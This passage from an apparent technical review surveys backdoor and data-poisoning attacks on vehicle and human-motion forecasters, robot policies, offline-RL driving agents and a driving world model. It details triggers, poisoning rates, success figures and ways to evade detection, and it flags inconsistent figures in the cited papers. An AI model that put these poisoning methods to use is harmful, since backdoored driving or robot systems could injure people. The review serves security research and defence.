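| Share of data the attacker can access | HiVT, tCA | HiVT, tASR | MMTransformer, tCA | MMTransformer, tASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.3% | 91.1% | 84.2% | 78.6% |
| 80% | 93.6% | 90.9% | 78.2% | 79.7% |
| 50% | 83.3% | 86.1% | 70.6% | 72.4% |

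When the attacker lost half of the data, success fell by 5 to 6 points but tCA fell by 12 to 14, so the attack mainly became easier to notice. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues suggest this is because they optimised the attack for effect rather than secrecy.

A random half of a dataset contains the same mix of streets and manoeuvres as the whole. The experiment does not cover an attacker with a less representative part, such as a supplier who annotated only the recordings from one city. It is also unclear from the paper whether the attacker altered 5% of the full dataset or 5% of the accessible part. In the second case, an attacker with access to half the data would have altered only 2.5% of all samples, which would be the lowest poisoning rate anyone has tested on vehicle forecasters.

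### Figures that cannot all be right

The November 2023 preprint contains two experiments with identical results. One varies the number of attacking vehicles from one to four. The other varies the poisoning rate from 5% to 50%. Because the success rates match to the second decimal place, a single table can show both:

| Victim | One vehicle / 5% poisoned | Two vehicles / 10% poisoned | Three vehicles / 20% poisoned | Four vehicles / 50% poisoned |
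|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiVT | 91.11% | 94.29% | 95.47% | 98.02% |
| TNT | 90.74% | 92.65% | 95.78% | 96.22% |
| MMTransformer | 79.99% | 80.07% | 84.63% | 87.27% |
| LaneGCN | 89.24% | 90.37% | 91.58% | 93.23% |

The first column should match because both experiments use one vehicle at 5% as their standard setting. The other twelve figures should be independent. There is no reason why adding a second vehicle to each poisoned scene should have exactly the same effect as poisoning twice as many scenes, even on one model, let alone four.

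Some hints suggest that the second table, on poisoning rates, is the wrong one. For LaneGCN with two vehicles, the first table gives a tCA of 83.66% and a success rate of 90.37%. The same pair of numbers appears in the second table at 10% poisoning, but there 83.66% is given as the success rate with randomly chosen samples. The preprint's graph of the poisoning rates also seems to show different success rates from the table. Someone may have used the vehicle table as a template for the poisoning-rate table and accidentally left old numbers in it, but this is only a guess.

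Pourkeshavarz and colleagues' CVPR paper has the same abstract as the preprint. The abstract contains no figures, so it neither repeats nor corrects the duplicated ones.

The main results do not depend on either table. The errors and success rates for the six models at 5% come from a separate set of experiments, as do the tests with raster maps and with partial access to the data. The advantage of choosing samples by gradient also holds at 5%, because the success rates there match the main results. However, the duplicated figures cannot support any estimate of how much an attacker gains from a second vehicle or from a higher poisoning rate. At most one of those two sets of numbers can be right, and neither is safe to quote until someone repeats the experiments.

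The figures for how stronger attacks affect ordinary forecasts are somewhat more reliable, because they are not duplicated in the same way. With four attacking vehicles, HiVT's tCA fell from 95% to 71%. With half of the training data poisoned, LaneGCN's fell to 42%, meaning that more than half of its ordinary forecasts became at least half a metre worse, which in effect makes the damage to the model obvious.

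The columns appear to be swapped in the supplement's test of different thresholds, as in its noise test, but here the error is harder to correct. The table gives a success rate of 95.30% at the 1 m threshold, while the main paper gives 91.11%. If 91.11% is right, the table's rate of 93.66% at 1.5 m must be wrong, because every forecast that is worse by 1.5 m is also worse by 1 m. Swapping the full columns does not reproduce the main paper's figures. The claim that most successes still count under a stricter threshold may well be true, but this table is weak evidence for it.

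### Bent roads and the true map

The disguise depends on the victim not knowing the road's real shape. With the paper's settings, and assuming the map coordinates are in metres, the lanes shift sideways by up to 11.5 m, or three lane widths, with the largest shift about 33 m past the start of the bend. Anyone who laid the altered map over the original would see the change immediately.

Forecasting datasets make this comparison easy. nuScenes and Argoverse were recorded in a few cities, and many samples share the same streets. If a street appears in 100 samples and an attacker bends it in five, a program could find the five altered samples without the original map, because the other 95 still show the street straight. An attacker who bent the street in all 100 would avoid this contradiction but would also have to move every recorded car on it.

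A company that operates self-driving cars has a further safeguard because its vehicles need a correct map to drive. If the company trains its forecaster with that same map, an outside supplier of recorded movement cannot alter it. An attacker would need access to the map itself, and an 11.5 m error in the map would cause problems well before anyone performed a trigger.

The attack is more plausible against someone who downloads ready-made training samples. Researchers often store a small piece of the map with each sample, and shift and rotate the scene to centre the target vehicle. If the sample no longer records where the scene took place, the victim has to work out the location before comparing the roads.

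Pourkeshavarz and colleagues test none of this. They check that the false path stays on the bent road and points along it. In the supplement, they describe stealth as partly subjective and measure it by how well the attack survives defences. No person or program in their experiments compared the bent roads with a map, so the evidence supports only the claim that the poisoned scenes are internally consistent.

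A smaller bend would be harder to notice and might still be enough. *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map Based Attacks* found that small changes to the map at run time worsened forecasts on nuScenes, so forecasters are sensitive to the map. Neither this result nor the attack on HiVT and the other models shows whether small bends in the training data could implant a backdoor.

### Comparison with hand-designed triggers

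Messaoud and colleagues claimed that their attacks have smaller side effects than *IMPOSITION* and need fewer assumptions. The claim about assumptions is only partly right. Their attacker needs one car instead of several, and no surrogate model or lengthy optimisation, but must also rewrite the target vehicle's future, which the optimised version of *IMPOSITION* does not change. An attacker who could add vehicles to a dataset but not change the existing tracks could use only *IMPOSITION*.

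The claim also compares their work with the older of the two attacks. The rewritten version needs only one vehicle on the road, which removes the main practical advantage of the hand-designed trigger. It still has the extra requirements of a surrogate, optimisation and an altered map.

Side effects are harder to compare. On nuScenes, a composite trigger at 5% poisoning raised Autobot's clean error from 3.5 m by less than a metre, or less than 29%. The rewritten attack on the same dataset raised PGP's by 0.12 m from 0.94 m (13%) and LaPred's by 0.25 m from 1.22 m (20%). Without a more exact figure for Autobot, these results do not show which attack did less damage. The Autobot error is also for a single forecast path, whereas the low errors of PGP and LaPred suggest that theirs count only the best of several. Best-of-k scoring can miss damage to the other paths.

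The two papers' measures of success have even less in common. One is the distance between the forecast and the path the attacker wanted, and the other is the number of forecasts whose error grew by more than a metre. Comparing the scores therefore does not show which attack works better.

The 2025 article by Messaoud and colleagues does not close the gap, because Pourkeshavarz and colleagues attacked neither Autobot nor Wayformer. Its abstract mentions attack success rates without defining them. A fair test would poison the same recordings in each way at the same rate, train the same forecaster on each version, and report the single-path error on clean data and the distance to each attacker's chosen path. Nobody has published such a test, though it would take little new work because both groups used nuScenes.

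## Experiments on human body motion and robot policies

The attacks on driving forecasters gave the attacker rough control over the forecast at best. Xu and colleagues achieved much closer control over a model that forecasts how one person's joints will move. Other researchers have poisoned robot policies, which choose a robot's actions instead of forecasting movement.

### Forecasting body joints

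In the Human3.6M experiments of Xu and colleagues, the model receives 50 poses (two seconds) and forecasts the next 25 (one second). Each pose gives the 3D positions of 22 joints, so the input contains 3,300 numbers. One car's past in nuScenes contains at most ten numbers, which leaves much less room for a distinctive trigger.

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-constrained Attack against Convolution-based Human Motion Prediction*, illustrate the danger with a factory robot that works around people. If the robot wrongly forecasts where a worker's body will be, it may swing its arm into the worker. Their attack happens at run time and requires full knowledge of the model. It raised the forecast error of four models by 22% to 295%, but did not steer the forecasts towards a chosen movement.

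### Grafting an arm onto another body

Xu and colleagues attach the copied left arm at the other person's shoulder. If $s$ is the left shoulder, each arm joint $j$ in frame $n$ moves to

$$\tilde{X}_{j,n} = X_{s,n} + \left(\bar{X}^{\text{src}}_{j,n} - \bar{X}^{\text{src}}_{s,n}\right)$$

The bracketed term is the joint's offset from the shoulder in the scaled source recording. In the paper's example, the source recording shows someone walking. The walker's left arm replaces the footballer's, and from frame 51 every joint follows the walker's displacements.

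The researchers' checks on acceleration, jerk and bone length also covered CMU-Mocap, a second motion-capture dataset:

| | Human3.6M, clean | Human3.6M, poisoned | CMU-Mocap, clean | CMU-Mocap, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest acceleration | 44.14 | 43.65 | 13.79 | 13.61 |
| Largest jerk | 72.66 | 75.72 | 23.14 | 24.58 |
| Average bone length change | 238.87 | 239.08 | 337.19 | 337.35 |

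The similar maxima show that the most extreme poisoned recording is about as extreme as the most extreme clean one, but they are little evidence about typical recordings. Each recording's score is also an average over all joints and more than 70 time steps, which would dilute a sudden change at frame 51, where the false movement begins.

The bone-length figures are harder to accept. The paper's formula defines them as the change in a bone's length from one frame to the next. If the unit is millimetres, the clean recordings' value of 239 would mean that bones stretch or shrink by about 24 cm per frame. Since 239 mm is a plausible average bone length, the table may report length instead of change.

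The method for replacing the future does not preserve bone lengths. Suppose the person in the altered recording is sitting with a 45 cm thigh pointing straight forward, and the replacement motion comes from a walker whose thigh, also 45 cm long, swings from vertical to 30 degrees forward. Relative to the hip, the walker's knee moves 22.5 cm forward and 6 cm up. Adding that displacement to the seated person's knee makes the thigh about 68 cm long. If the researchers applied their formula as written, checking whether each bone's length stays constant over time could expose many poisoned recordings.

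A human viewer might notice too. Duan and colleagues found that their altered movements looked almost unchanged in still pictures but were more noticeable when animated. Xu and colleagues report no test in which people watched the poisoned recordings.

### Millimetre control

The researchers attacked two forecasters, LTD and HRI. LTD treats the skeleton as a graph of connected joints, and HRI refines LTD by comparing the current movement with earlier ones. The table shows the errors, in millimetres, for forecasts one second ahead with 10% of the training samples poisoned.

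| Forecaster and dataset | Clean error, unpoisoned model | Clean error, poisoned model | Error against attacker's motion, unpoisoned model | Error against attacker's motion, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTD, Human3.6M | 118.3 | 121.1 | 168.5 | 7.1 |
| HRI, Human3.6M | 123.9 | 121.1 | 170.3 | 7.4 |
| LTD, CMU-Mocap | 89.8 | 88.9 | 231.5 | 8.9 |
| HRI, CMU-Mocap | 89.1 | 87.3 | 239.5 | 7.4 |

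For LTD on Human3.6M, these errors mean the backdoor moved the average joint by 16 to 18 cm. Whether that would cause a collision depends on how much distance the robot keeps from people.

If failed forecasts looked like those of the unpoisoned model, the attack can have failed at most about 4% of the time, because a higher failure rate would have pushed the average error above 7.1 mm. By contrast, the average error in the driving experiments of Messaoud and colleagues is compatible with frequent failures. The body-motion attack also worked across all 15 types of activity in the test, with average errors between 5.9 mm for giving directions and 9.5 mm for sitting down.

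A much smaller share of poison was enough for most of this effect. These are again errors one second ahead, in millimetres:

| Share poisoned | LTD on Human3.6M, clean error | LTD on Human3.6M, error against attacker's motion | HRI on CMU-Mocap, clean error | HRI on CMU-Mocap, error against attacker's motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 118.3 | 168.5 | 89.1 | 239.5 |
| 2% | 115.4 | 13.8 | 88.1 | 46.2 |
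| 5% | 120.5 | 9.2 | 88.6 | 16.7 |
| 8% | 116.7 | 8.6 | 87.0 | 8.2 |
| 10% | 121.1 | 7.1 | 87.3 | 7.4 |
| 15% | 118.3 | 5.8 | 89.9 | 6.9 |

The clean error shows no consistent trend as the poisoning rate increases. With LTD, it was lowest at 2% and the same at 15% as without poison. The increase from 118.3 to 121.1 mm at 10% is therefore probably ordinary variation between training runs. Someone who checked only the clean error would have no reason to suspect any of these models.

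### Why control is tighter than in driving

The poisoned LTD model predicted the attacker's motion one second ahead 17 times more accurately than genuine motion. This is probably because the attacker's motion is a fixed template, while real people can do many things after the same two seconds of movement.

A braking response has to vary with the car's speed. A model that had memorised a stopping distance of 30 m would be 15 m off for six-second stops from either 5 m/s or 15 m/s. An attacker could use a fixed template by making the target vehicle stop instantly, but no real car can do that at speed, so an acceleration check would detect it.

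Research on robots gives this explanation some support. *State Backdoor* (2026) attacks models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. It reports that random false movements work poorly in real-world settings and severely damage normal behaviour, because they vary too much for the model to learn a consistent pattern. It instead reverses the sign of every genuine action. The resulting movements still differ between samples but follow one simple rule, so a response may not need to be identical every time for a model to learn it.

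The comparison with driving is not controlled, because the body forecasts are also much shorter. Training Autobot on a fixed false displacement, or LTD on one that depends on walking speed, would show how much the template contributes.

### No test with a person or a robot

Xu and colleagues inserted the trigger into recorded test data by computer, using the same source recording as in training. No person performed the arm movement, and no robot acted on the false forecast. No later study appears to have tested either. The closest physical work Xu and colleagues cite is a 2024 study of backdoors in skeleton action recognition, where a model classifies an action instead of forecasting the next movement.

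Timing would be a problem in a live test. The trigger lasts exactly the two seconds that the model observes, but a robot would update its forecast continually. With a new pose every 40 ms, the complete movement would line up with the input for only one forecast, and would be shifted by one frame in the next. If the backdoor tolerated no shift, the robot would receive a single false forecast and then a normal one 40 ms later, probably before it had moved far.

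The direction the person faces could also matter, because the formula copies the arm's direction from the source without turning it to match the new body. Unless the recordings were already aligned, someone facing the other way would have to make the movement backwards relative to their own chest. The paper does not describe an alignment step.

The researchers also did not test whether similar arm movements set off the backdoor by accident, as similar manoeuvres did in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*. An attacker could reduce this risk by adding movements that resemble the trigger, paired with their genuine futures, to the training data, but this would mean altering more samples.

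### Pedestrians around robots

Robots that move through crowds usually need to predict where each pedestrian will walk, not the position of each body joint. No published study appears to have planted a backdoor in a pedestrian forecaster for robot navigation. Saadatnejad and colleagues showed that small input changes at run time can mislead pedestrian forecasters, but this does not show that poisoned training data can.

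The vehicle experiments are probably a better guide to pedestrian forecasting than the body-motion ones, because pedestrian forecasters also work on the tracks of several agents and learn how they affect one another. Messaoud and colleagues found that one vehicle's manoeuvre can change the forecast for another, and this could plausibly carry over to pedestrians. Attackers on foot would have some advantages, since they could stop suddenly without much danger, and two people can walk in step far more easily than two drivers can synchronise their cars.

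Pedestrians often stop, turn and walk in step, so ordinary behaviour would weaken a backdoor triggered by these movements and set it off by accident. An attacker would need a rarer trigger, such as a particular sequence of steps and pauses. How much poisoned data this would take is unknown.

### Policies output actions

A forecast affects a robot only through its planner, whereas a policy's output moves the robot directly. A poisoned policy is therefore easier to evaluate, because researchers can run it and see whether the task fails. For the same reason, an attack's high success rate against a policy is weak evidence of how a planner would respond to a false forecast. Video world models, such as the one poisoned in *BadDreamer*, are a separate case.

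Three studies show how much the attacker's access can vary. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) alters recorded images. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, 2026) adds false recordings to a dataset for a real robot arm. *TrojanTO* mainly alters a finished model but also tests poisoned data alone.

| | Kalra and colleagues | Bühler and Schutera | *TrojanTO* |
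|---|---|---|---|
| Access before use | Full training dataset | Can add recordings | Can change the finished model's parameters |
| Trigger | Coloured patch in the camera image | A word in the instruction | Changed numbers in the robot's state |
| Access during use | Alters the camera image; the timed attack also reads action probabilities | Inserts the word into the instruction | Alters the state readings |
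| Test | Racing game | Real robot arm | Simulated robots |

### Correct actions, false association

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to copy recorded demonstrations. Kalra and colleagues used a simulated racing game in which the policy takes a small image of the track as input and outputs one of five actions: accelerate, brake, turn left, turn right or do nothing. Another trained program supplied the demonstrations.

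The researchers placed a red patch of 3 by 3 pixels in the corner of 5% of the images in which the demonstrator accelerated, or 2.31% of the whole dataset. They changed none of the recorded actions, so the actions would still look correct when checked against the track. The policy still learned to associate the patch with accelerating. In one test averaged over ten training runs, it accelerated in 96.5% of images with the patch, compared with 30.8% for the baseline without one. Its average score in normal driving was 839, against 841 for the baseline. When the researchers used a less conspicuous patch of random noise, the policy accelerated in 80.4% of images with the patch.

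The effect on driving depended heavily on timing. When the attacker showed the red patch at 100 random moments, the average score fell only from 833 to 795. When the researchers chose moments at which the policy was almost certain of some action other than accelerating, such as in a sharp bend, the average score fell to −4,732. Scores varied widely, with a standard error of 1,179 over 100 runs, so a few very bad runs may account for much of the fall. The noise patch did less damage, with a score of 577 when timed in the same way.

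This clean-label method resembles the untested idea of adding a trigger to recordings of genuine right turns. The racing result weakens the objection that a model would ignore such a trigger, because the policy learned the patch even though the track already helped explain why the demonstrator accelerated. But a patch with the same pixels in the same place is unusually easy to learn, while a movement varies each time someone performs it.

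Timing probably matters for driving forecasters too. A false forecast of braking may have no effect on an empty road but matter a great deal when another car follows closely. The timed attack requires access to the forecaster's probabilities, which an attacker on the road cannot read, but that attacker can still see the traffic and wait for a dangerous moment.

### A few recordings on a real arm

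Bühler and Schutera attacked smolVLA, a small model that takes camera images, a text instruction and a robot arm's current joint positions, and returns a sequence of new positions. They recorded 400 demonstrations in which an inexpensive SO-101 arm picks up a Lego brick and places it on a black square. They trained a publicly available version of the model on 320 of these.

Each poisoned recording repeated the first camera view of a genuine one for the full 15 seconds, had the invented word "!Imperio" before the instruction, and replaced every action with one fixed joint position. Models trained with zero, one or three such recordings added each made 30 attempts without the word and 90 with it.

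| Poisoned recordings added | Success without the word | Success with the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% |

The unpoisoned model also did much worse when the strange word appeared, so the fair comparison for the 6.7% result with one poisoned recording is 27.8%, not 50%. With one recording, the arm still moved roughly as it should but rarely finished the task. It went to the attacker's fixed position only with three poisoned recordings, which gave the attacker control over what the robot did instead of the task.

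The three poisoned recordings make up less than 1% of the training set, but each contains many time steps, so the model was trained on far more than three false examples. Each driving scene likewise yields many forecasting samples. The trigger is also ideal for the attacker because no clean instruction contains it. Three poisoned driving scenes might still not be enough, because a manoeuvre used as a trigger can occur by chance and a false path usually has to fit the traffic.

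The growth of open robot data prompted the study, but the researchers poisoned their own recordings rather than a public dataset. They estimate that an attacker would need to contribute about 230 recordings to reach the same 1% share of the LeRobot community dataset, which contains about 22,900, but they did not test this. Far fewer might work if the number of poisoned recordings matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for language models.

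### When altering stored data is not enough

The main attack in *TrojanTO* alters part of a trained model's behaviour by retraining the model with only ten recordings, about 0.3% of an average dataset in the tests. The attacker changes the model's parameters directly, so this is not data poisoning in the sense used for forecasters, and the 0.3% is not comparable with poisoning rates in attacks on forecasters.

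For the forecasting question, a comparison in the appendix is more useful. It alters stored recordings and leaves the training procedure alone. Each cell below gives the attack success rate followed by normal performance as a share of the unpoisoned model's:

| Attack | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of recordings | 62.3% / 98.6% | 9.3% / 93.0% | 0% / 98.3% |
| 30% of recordings | 90.7% / 95.5% | 20.3% / 93.8% | 1.7% / 97.0% |
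| 50% of recordings | 96.0% / 97.2% | 22.7% / 94.5% | 3.0% / 93.3% |
| 70% of recordings | 96.7% / 89.0% | 30.0% / 92.5% | 26.7% / 54.2% |
| 90% of recordings | 100% / 84.8% | 17.7% / 89.2% | 100% / 6.4% |
| Changing the finished model | 86.0% / 100% | 100% / 94.5% | 100% / 98.7% |

Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d are simulated bodies that learn to move forward. Attacks using altered data worked well on Hopper and poorly on HalfCheetah. On Walker2d, they succeeded reliably only when the model could hardly walk.

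Altering 10% of the recordings gave very different results in another experiment in the same paper, with success rates of 100% on HalfCheetah and 99.3% on Walker2d for the same target action. The trigger changed other parts of the robot's state, which may explain the gap because that choice had a large effect in the paper's tests. In these tests, altering stored data therefore worked in both environments, but not reliably.

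The paper reports overall average success rates of 36.9% for the data-only attack and 71.9% for *TrojanTO*. These averages also need caution, because the underlying results for the 10% runs in the table above list success and normal performance in each other's columns. Correcting those runs would lower the data-only average.

The success rate also depended on the target action. *TrojanTO* succeeded in 97.9% of tests on average when the target was every motor at its maximum, but the rate fell to 55.0% when each motor had to take a different intermediate value. Both targets are fixed, so a fixed template does not guarantee close control. Extreme values may be easier to produce because the model's output only has to reach its limit, and positions on a road have no equivalent limit.

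Another test measured how precisely an attacker must reproduce the trigger. Random errors of up to 10% in the trigger lowered success from 98.0% to 77.7% on Walker2d and from 89.5% to 87.0% on Hopper, and had no effect on HalfCheetah. An imprecise trigger can therefore still work, but its success varies even between similar simulated bodies. Xu and colleagues did not report such a test for their arm movement.

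## Simulation experiments on driving and control

The experiments on poisoned vehicle forecasters measured how far the forecasts moved, but not what a vehicle would do next. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (2024) found that most studies in the wider field also rely on ADE and FDE, and pointed out that a large average error does not by itself lead to a collision. Measuring the effect on driving requires a closed-loop test, in which the vehicle acts on the forecasts and its actions change what it observes next. An open-loop test only scores outputs on recorded data, where nothing reacts.

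### A false cut-in and a hidden one

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with another car 20 metres behind it. A backdoor makes the forecaster wrongly predict that a car in the next lane will cut in, so the planner brakes at 6 m/s². If the ego vehicle brakes to a stop, and the following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the following car needs 30 metres more than the ego vehicle to stop. It has only 20, so it would hit the ego vehicle from behind. But if the false forecast lasts just half a second, the ego vehicle slows only to 17 m/s. The car behind would then take more than six seconds to close the gap, which gives its driver plenty of time to react.

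Now suppose that a car really does cut in and the backdoor hides it. This car is 35 metres ahead, drives at 10 m/s and will be fully in the ego vehicle's lane in three seconds. The ego vehicle gains 10 metres on it every second. If the ego vehicle starts braking after $t$ seconds, the deceleration it needs to avoid a collision is

$$a = \frac{10^2}{2\,(35 - 10t)}$$

| Braking starts | Gap left | Deceleration needed |
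|---|---|---|
| At once, from a correct forecast | 35 m | 1.4 m/s² |
| After 2 s, as the car crosses the lane marking | 15 m | 3.3 m/s² |
| After 3 s, when the car is in the lane | 5 m | 10 m/s² |

The last figure is about the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road, and half a second later there is no gap left. A hidden cut-in can therefore cause a crash between two cars, while a false one is dangerous mainly when another car is following closely.

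The attacks on vehicle forecasters mostly aimed to make them predict false hazards. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues made their forecaster predict that the attacker's car would turn towards the ego vehicle, and Messaoud and colleagues made theirs predict that the target vehicle would brake. The attack by Messaoud and colleagues could also hide a hazard by making the forecaster predict that the target would turn right. An ego vehicle following the target might then slow down too late if the target braked, because the forecast showed the lane clearing.

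### What can absorb the error

Forecasters run again at short, fixed intervals, and the planner updates its path each time, so one bad forecast matters little unless the next ones are bad too. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, attacked three forecasters at run time by slightly changing a car's path. On a dataset of urban driving, Zhang and colleagues compared misleading one forecast with misleading every forecast for three seconds:

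| | One forecast | Every forecast for 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in ADE | 239% | 142% |
| Average sideways error | 2.49 m | 0.95 m |
| Share of errors above 1.85 m (half a lane) | 53.6% | 22% |

The longer attack is weaker because each position in the path has to work for several overlapping forecasts. A backdoor has a similar problem if its trigger fills the whole input, because the trigger is out of position by the next forecast. The arm movement used by Xu and colleagues and the two-second braking used by Messaoud and colleagues are both triggers of this kind. Messaoud and colleagues scored each forecast separately, so their results do not show how long the false forecast would last.

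Using several forecast paths protects better against a hidden cut-in than against a false one. If the planner brakes for a cut-in on any reasonably likely path, one false cut-in among five paths makes it brake, but the backdoor has to remove a real cut-in from all five to hide it. Only one of the forecasters Zhang and colleagues tested produced several paths, and they used only its most probable one, so their experiments do not test this protection.

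Collision checks also protect better against hidden cut-ins than against false ones. The planner compares the forecast paths with its own intended path, so a false path that leads elsewhere has no effect. The planner also receives each road user's current position, as *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes. A check on current positions would detect a hidden cut-in once the car crossed the lane marking, which is still early enough in the example above. It offers little protection against a false cut-in, because the car's current position is consistent with one.

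Planning can also make a prediction error worse. Wang and colleagues note that a planner searching for the best action can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. If the forecaster wrongly predicts that a lane will be clear, a planner searching for the quickest safe route is likely to choose that lane.

### Run-time attacks and a real car

The planner receives the same kind of wrong forecast whether poisoned data or a run-time attack caused it. Experiments with run-time attacks are therefore useful evidence of how a planner reacts to a wrong forecast, but not of whether poisoning can produce one.

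In one case study by Zhang and colleagues, a car drives alongside the ego vehicle. Shifting the other car's path by at most half a metre increased the forecast's average leftward error from 0.18 to 1.27 m. Three consecutive forecasts showed the car crossing the ego vehicle's path. Under the planning rules of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, the ego vehicle would try to stop before the crossing point, which would require a deceleration of 12 m/s². Ordinary tyres cannot brake that hard, so the actual deceleration would be lower.

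The researchers reproduced the attack on Apollo 6.0 in a simulator. A falsely predicted cut-in made the vehicle brake, but the rear-end collision they warn about is inferred. They also report that 62% of their attacks across all models and datasets shifted the forecast by more than half a lane width. They consider errors this large likely to change the vehicle's decisions, but the figure doesn't measure how a planner would react.

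*AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) made a simulated vehicle leave the road or collide with others. The attack raised general measures of forecast error by more than 50% but measures designed to reflect planning by only 37%, which suggests that some of the extra error would not have affected planning.

*Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) points out that earlier attack methods may change the manoeuvre of the attacker's car, which can cancel the attack's practical effect. For example, if the car actually starts to change lanes, a forecast of a lane change is correct, and braking is the right response.

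Lou and colleagues used a parked car, so the attack did not require driving a precise path. They placed two pieces of cardboard near it, which changed the laser reflections and made the detector misjudge the car's position and heading. The tracker registered these errors as movement, and the forecaster predicted that the parked car would drive off.

In tests on their own vehicle, the researchers found that cardboard placed at random positions produced a false path that pointed away from the vehicle and posed no threat. They then searched exhaustively for better positions, and the resulting false path crossed the vehicle's route and made the planner brake suddenly. The same positions no longer worked when the vehicle approached at a different speed. The researchers then developed a method that targets the moment the vehicle reaches a fixed point on the road, and they report that it worked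 at various speeds. The method requires full knowledge of the victim's detector, tracker and forecaster.

They also report a "collision rate" of up to 63% on nuScenes. This figure probably counts how often the false paths found by their method intersect the victim's planned route, which they call an illusory collision. It does not count crashes, because nuScenes is a recording and the car in the attack is parked. In the physical trial, a false forecast made a real vehicle brake suddenly, a planning failure that could cause a crash in traffic.

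### Several cars as the trigger

*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (NeurIPS 2025) tested a movement-triggered backdoor in closed loop. The attack targets driving policies trained by offline reinforcement learning, meaning they learned from recorded driving and rewards without practising in traffic. These policies have no separate forecaster and no planner to check their output.

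The researchers assume a malicious annotation company with access to the full training set but no control over training. They designed three triggers:

- two cars pass the ego vehicle simultaneously, one on each side;
- one car passes on one side while another overtakes;
- one car brakes suddenly ahead on the left while another overtakes.

They combined each with two target actions, a sudden left turn and sudden braking, making six attacks.

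The researchers wrote each trigger's regions and time windows in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time. Simulated drivers tried different starting positions and speeds. A program scored how well the resulting paths met the conditions and kept changing the settings until it found paths that satisfied them. In the poisoned recordings, they replaced the ego vehicle's action with the target action and set its reward to half the maximum.

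The policies were trained on data that was 10% poisoned and tested in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, on maps of three difficulty levels. The table shows how often the car failed to reach its destination when the trigger was present and the policy had been trained with the Coptidice algorithm. Each cell lists the results for the easy, medium and hard maps, in that order.

| Trigger | Sudden left turn | Sudden braking |
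|---|---|---|
| Two cars pass together | 100% / 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| One passes, one overtakes | 100% / 100% / 89% | 85% / 76% / 70% |
| One brakes, one overtakes | 90% / 73% / 56% | 81% / 77% / 53% |

Another table in the paper swaps the medium and hard results for the middle row's left turn, so the order of those two maps is uncertain. Without the trigger, the poisoned policies failed in none of the runs on the easy map and in 15% to 34% of runs on the other two. A clean policy failed in 0%, 23% and 18% of runs on the three maps.

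These are mission failure rates, not crash rates. A car that turns sharply left is likely to leave the road, and the paper describes such cars hitting the roadside. A car that brakes and never moves again also fails its mission, but without hitting anything. The simulator separately penalizes leaving the road and hitting a vehicle, but the paper does not report how often each happened.

The success of the attack also depended on the training algorithm. The table gives mission failure rates for all five policies, again on the easy, medium and hard maps:

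| Training algorithm | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 33% / 45% / 35% | 90% / 71% / 31% |
| BCQ | 0% / 28% / 37% | 69% / 83% / 78% |
| Coptidice | 0% / 15% / 33% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Behavioural cloning on safe recordings only | 35% / 48% / 36% | 92% / 73% / 71% |
| CDT, designed for safety | 15% / 32% / 34% | 73% / 69% / 65% |

On the hard map, the trigger had no visible effect on ordinary behavioural cloning. Training only on safe recordings did not exclude the poisoned ones, because their low safety costs let them pass the filter.

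#### Near misses and chance activation

The researchers used negative training to stop a policy poisoned with the two-car pass from reacting to near misses of the trigger, such as a single passing car. They added as many examples of near misses, paired with the correct driving response, as there were poisoned recordings. Without negative training, near misses caused mission failure in every run on all three maps. With it, the failure rates fell to 0%, 9% and 11%, while the two-car pass still caused failure in every run.

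The near-miss test also shows that the traffic alone does not explain the failures, because the poisoned policy usually did not fail when similar cars drove around it in slightly different ways. The main results leave open whether such traffic might be difficult for any policy, since they do not include a clean policy driving among the trigger cars.

The policy may have learned to react to where the two cars are at one moment rather than to their full paths, because its input, as the paper describes it, contains the car's own state, its route and the current distances to surrounding objects, but no history of how the other cars moved. The backdoor responded to passes at speeds from 25 to 80 mph, and counterexamples at other speeds failed to restrict it to 60 mph. This range of speeds makes the trigger easier for an attacker to perform and easier to set off by accident.

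To estimate how often that would happen, the researchers searched a sample of US traffic recorded in 2005 and 2006. Simultaneous passes made up 0.13% of all passes. If other cars pass each vehicle 100 times a day, a fleet of 500 would encounter the trigger about 65 times a day.

These results show that the movements of several cars can trigger a dangerous action in closed loop. They are weaker evidence about poisoned forecasters, because the attacker can only make the forecaster predict a false path and must rely on the planner to choose a dangerous response.

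### The rider who disappears

*BadDreamer* (June 2026) comes closer to that situation because it poisons only the prediction. The researchers fine-tuned a video world model, VaViM, on the clips with the vanishing delivery rider. They then trained a separate action module, VaVAM, on correct driving paths. VaVAM plans the ego vehicle's path from the poisoned VaViM's internal representation.

The attack counted as a success on the world model if the rider was missing from all four predicted frames, and as a success on the action if the planned path continued forward when the car should have yielded. The joint rate includes only test clips in which both happened.

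| Model and object in view | Rider erased | Unsafe path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, yellow rider | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% poisoned, yellow rider | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% poisoned, yellow rider | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
| 5% poisoned, blue rider | 34.2% | 29.7% | 24.6% |
| 5% poisoned, yellow bicycle | 39.9% | 36.8% | 31.4% |

For the control objects, the "rider erased" column shows how often the model produced the same false clear road.

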